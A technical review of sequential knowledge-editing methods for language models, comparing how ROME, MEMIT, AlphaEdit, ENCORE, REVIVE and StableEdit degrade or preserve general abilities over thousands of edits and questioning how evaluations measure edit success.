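Even if they did, the mistake may not explain their result for Llama2-7B. The version of ROME that Yang and colleagues ran produced disabling edits, so it must have had a fault of this kind, yet it edited 107 ordinary facts in the same model with almost no loss. Either Li et al. edited one of the rare facts that disable the model, or the two set-ups differed in some other way. Gupta and colleagues tested r-ROME only on GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, so their 5,000 edits don't show how many the repaired method could make to Llama2-7B.

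The evidence rules out a fixed limit of "a few dozen" edits for ROME. With the original code, a model can collapse on the first edit or remain nearly unchanged after 107.

In *Model Editing at Scale*, GPT-J broke after about 1,400 MEMIT edits made one at a time, but the fact that triggered the break was harmless when edited first. MEMIT's objective suggests one reason why that single edit did no harm. The objective tolerates a small error on each new fact, so solving it for one fact in one layer gives ROME's intended formula with 1 added to the denominator, which keeps the denominator from approaching zero. The researchers themselves suspect that spreading the change over several layers helps. Neither protection is complete, since the hard facts also collapsed Llama2-7B under MEMIT, in fewer than 60 edits. Correcting ROME's keys doesn't prevent that collapse or the damage that builds up over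 many MEMIT edits.

The low limit for KN still holds because KN doesn't use ROME's formula. Gu and colleagues also saw KN ruin a model with one edit, which agrees with Li et al.'s score of 0 after ten edits.

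## Editors built to survive thousands of edits

Correcting ROME's keys prevents the sudden collapses but not the slow damage that builds up over many edits. Since late 2024, several groups have designed editors to limit this damage, and some report tens of thousands of edits with little loss of general abilities. These editors usually write 100 facts per weight change, whereas Li et al. mostly wrote one.

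### How the damage builds up

The norm of a weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the matrix's overall size. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) tracked this norm while writing 10,000 COUNTERFACT facts into Llama3-8B, 100 at a time. MEMIT made the norms of the edited matrices grow more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit roughly doubled them. The norms of matrices in the other layers stayed the same.

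This growth matters because each module in a transformer adds its output to a running total. After $L$ layers, the total is

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a^i + \sum_{i=1}^{L} m^i$$

where $h^0$ is the starting vector for a word, $a^i$ is the output of the attention module in layer $i$ and $m^i$ is the output of the feed-forward module. If a few of the $m^i$ become very long, they swamp everything else. In the unedited model, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the combined length of these vectors. Its share rose to 7% after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together made up 85%. This helps the new facts override the old ones, but it also drowns out the layers that the model needs for other tasks.

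Gupta and colleagues also found that editors make the model too confident in new facts. Llama3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in training and 0.77 to facts written by MEMIT.

The ENCORE editor changes MEMIT in two ways. It stops searching for a target value soon after the new answer becomes the most likely one, and it penalizes moving the edited weights $\hat{W}$ away from the original weights $W_0$ by adding the term $\lambda_n\lVert \hat{W}-W_0\rVert^2$. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, edit success was 88.8%, compared with 49.7% for plain MEMIT. The average over six ability tests stayed close to the unedited model's. Each test had only 100 questions, so a single score has a margin of error of up to ten points and could miss a moderate loss.

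The norm penalty accounted for most of the improvement in Llama2-7B's abilities, which suggests that norm growth causes damage. It can't be the only cause, though, because the same penalty didn't appreciably help when Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET, a version of ROME that can write facts in batches.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked at which parts of the matrix the edits disturb. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components:

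$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component takes the part of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest components of Llama3-8B's feed-forward matrices, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its score on four language tasks. Guessing would account for part of that, since the tasks have only a few possible answers. A second experiment, in which they added random noise of a fixed size, is more convincing. The noise did serious harm when added to the strongest components and very little when added to the weakest.

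They then used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts in 20 rounds of 100. The model's general abilities began to fall after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20, when its strongest directions had turned nearly at right angles to the originals. But the overall similarity of the strongest components dropped sharply only after about round 15, so the timing alone doesn't show that one change caused the other.

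Their remedy, REVIVE, provides a better test. It takes the weight change from any editor, removes every part that reads from or writes to the strongest directions, and applies the rest. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original scores. Without it, MEMIT and RECT brought scores close to zero within 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit did so after 8,000. REVIVE also limited norm growth. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. Rotated directions and larger norms may therefore be two signs of the same damage.

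Zhang and colleagues also ran REVIVE for 20,000 edits, made in 200 weight changes. In that run they scored only the edits and the generated text, so their evidence on general abilities stops at 10,000 edits.

### What AlphaEdit guarantees

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent interference by restricting where an edit can go. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the facts to preserve. AlphaEdit finds the directions that those keys don't use and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them, so that $PK_0=0$. If the editor adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$, then

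$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer returns the same values for the preserved facts as before. The editor chooses $\Delta$ by solving

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second keeps the change small and the third protects the earlier edits.

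As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose every preserved fact has the key $(1, 0)$, so edits may use only the second coordinate. A new fact has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its output has to rise by 1. If we ignore the two penalty terms, the weight change is $(0, 1.25)$, which raises the new fact's output by $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$ and leaves the output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged.

In a real model the guarantee is only approximate. Keys rarely leave a direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. If the preserved key in the example were $(1, 0.05)$, the edit would shift its output by about 0.06, and thousands of small shifts can add up. $K_0$ is also only an estimate, based on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and knowledge outside that sample may have no protection. AlphaEdit computes $P$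 once, from the unedited model, but edits to lower layers change the keys that reach higher ones, so a preserved fact can end up with a key that $P$ no longer protects.

The projection can also make the weights grow. If the new key were $(0.995, 0.1)$, almost all of it would lie in the forbidden direction, and the weight change would have to be $(0, 10)$ to have the same effect.

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into Llama3-8B in 20 updates to its weights and measured 98.9% edit success. The model's scores on six ability tests held steady up to 3,000 facts, or 30 updates.

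### The 2026 reproduction of AlphaEdit

In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and continued to 10,000 facts, again 100 per weight change. Their edit success after 2,000 facts matched the original within half a point on all three original models in the COUNTERFACT test. These are their ability scores for Llama3-8B:

| Facts written | Weight changes | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
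|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. XSTest mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer with how often it gives that answer when it should.

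MMLU scores declined over several thousand edits, but BoolQ fell from 0.61 to 0.15 in ten weight changes. XSTest dropped just as suddenly and then stayed at exactly 0.33. A model that gives the same response to every prompt would get that score on a balanced two-way test if F1 is averaged over both classes. So the refusal behavior has broken down, but the score doesn't show whether the model now refuses everything or nothing.

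Their summary that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits fits Llama3-8B but not the smaller Llama3.2-3B. That model's MMLU score dropped from 0.54 to 0.16 within the first 1,000 edited facts, which were applied in ten weight changes. Even so, its edit success was 97% at 2,000 facts.

Some scores seem to recover later, but I doubt that most of these recoveries are real. GPT-J's edit success fell to 48% at 5,000 facts and returned to 98% at 10,000. The later score covers all 10,000 facts, so if both tests edited the facts in the same order, the model must have recalled nearly all of the first 5,000 correctly by then. Editing other facts is very unlikely to have restored them, so a faulty measurement at 5,000 seems more likely. GPT2-XL's BoolQ score rose from 0.14 to 0.58 but then stayed there for six checkpoints in a row, which suggests that the model was giving the same answer to every question.

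The decline of Llama3-8B is better supported. Zhang and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit ruined the model after 8,000 edited facts, and Gupta and colleagues measured only 73% edit success after 10,000.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer model families. Edit success on COUNTERFACT was only 45% with Gemma-2 and 49% with Phi-3, compared with 99.8% with Qwen2.5-3B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause in Gemma-2 is an extra normalization step, which rescales a layer's output after the edited matrix has produced it. The Phi-3 score is weaker evidence about editing because the test prompts may not suit that model. Even before any edit, it gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France.

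The edited models' text was also incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable bug in the code that generates text, and replacing it appeared to fix the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. They couldn't determine whether the editing or another software fault caused the remaining incoherence.

### Editors that improve with more edits

*More Edits, More Stable* reports much longer runs of edits. It examines RLEdit, UltraEdit and a new editor, StableEdit, which all use lifelong normalization. For each new fact, these editors compute a gradient that shows how a layer's output should change. They keep a running average of all the gradients so far, subtract it from each new one and divide the result by the gradients' typical spread. They then solve for a weight change, penalizing large changes.

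Subtracting the average removes the part of the change that all the edits share, so the changes don't accumulate in the same direction. In GPT-J, successive weight changes were nearly at right angles to each other. The editors did better on the second half of a sequence when they had also made the edits in the first half, because the running averages were more accurate by then. StableEdit therefore makes a few practice edits first.

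On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all three editors largely preserved performance on five language tasks over 30,000 edits, applied in 300 weight changes. This is the best evidence here against a low general limit. Its main gap is that the five tasks don't include MMLU, on which Llama3-8B lost most of its score under AlphaEdit. The researchers continued to two million edits, but for those runs they report only how well the edits worked.

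The proof supporting the paper's explanation assumes that the typical gradient changes less and less as editing goes on. The researchers checked this indirectly, using their running estimates. They describe the result of removing normalization from StableEdit as a dramatic collapse. But on Mistral-7B, the scores without normalization are almost identical to the unedited model's, with edit success at 39.13% compared with 39.14% before editing. The edits in that test needed normalization to work at all, so the test can't show that normalization protected the model from damage.

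### Counting facts and counting weight changes

The table puts the main results on the same scale. All the models are versions of Llama with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Test | Facts written | Facts per weight change | Weight changes | General abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li et al., ROME | 50 | 1 | 50 | MMLU near chance |
| Li et al., MEMIT | 100 | 1 | 100 | MMLU down 1.6 points |
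| Zhang and colleagues, MEMIT | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | Almost complete collapse |
| Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit | 3,000 | 100 | 30 | MMLU almost unchanged |
| Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | MMLU F1 down from 0.61 to 0.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | Close to unedited on six small tests |
| Zhang and colleagues, REVIVE | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 86% of scores kept |
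| *More Edits, More Stable*, StableEdit | 30,000 | 100 | 300 | Close to unedited on five tasks |

Judging how much editing a model has undergone requires both the number of weight changes and the number of facts edited. MEMIT did little harm in 100 weight changes of one fact each but ruined a similar model in 20 changes of 100 facts each. The number of facts matters, so 10,000 edits made in batches are not equivalent to 100 single edits.

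For AlphaEdit, batch size might not matter if the keys and target values stayed fixed. The two penalty terms in its objective equal the amount by which a new change would worsen the fit to everything written so far, so writing the facts in many rounds would then give exactly the same weights as writing them all at once. In practice, the editor computes keys and targets from a model that earlier rounds have altered, so the number of rounds can still matter.

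A few tests do edit one fact per weight change, as Li et al. did. Zhang and colleagues made 3,000 single-fact changes to Llama3-8B with AlphaEdit and measured 94% edit success, compared with 51% for MEMIT. They also tested MEND on GPT-J, where edit success on ZsRE fell to 2.4% after 50 single-fact changes. With REVIVE added, edit success was still 81% after 1,000 changes. These runs show that edits can survive thousands of separate weight changes, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the runs affected general abilities.

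### Whether the edits work in real use

High ability scores mean little unless the edits also work, because an editor that does nothing preserves every ability. Gupta and colleagues point out that a large enough norm penalty would prevent all damage but also block every edit. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with an editor called NSE. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, it scored 86% on locality, but only 44% of its edits carried over to reworded prompts. Adding REVIVE raised success on reworded prompts to 92% but lowered locality to 66%.

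Even the more successful editors damage a model's knowledge of related facts. Unedited Llama3-8B scores about 90% on COUNTERFACT's locality test, which asks about close neighbours of the edited subjects. After 10,000 edits with ENCORE, it scored 60%. The edited model did well on general benchmarks but may still make thousands of new errors about similar subjects.

The usual tests also overstate how often edits succeed, because they commonly feed the model the correct answer word by word. *The Mirage of Model Editing* had models write their own answers, as they would for a real user. Single edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and much of that gap came from feeding models the answer. The editors also failed badly after 1,000 sequential edits. An editor can therefore preserve a model's abilities and still be of little use for correcting it.

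A model can also lose its general abilities while its edits still succeed. In Anand's September 2026 study, three of the five pairings of model and editing method scored at chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 1.00. MEMIT made those 1,000 edits in only ten weight changes.

Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept nearly all of its MMLU score after editing with MEMIT, became worse at judging which documents to trust. A developer who gives an edited model search results would depend on that ability, but the language tasks used to test ENCORE, REVIVE and StableEdit don't measure it.
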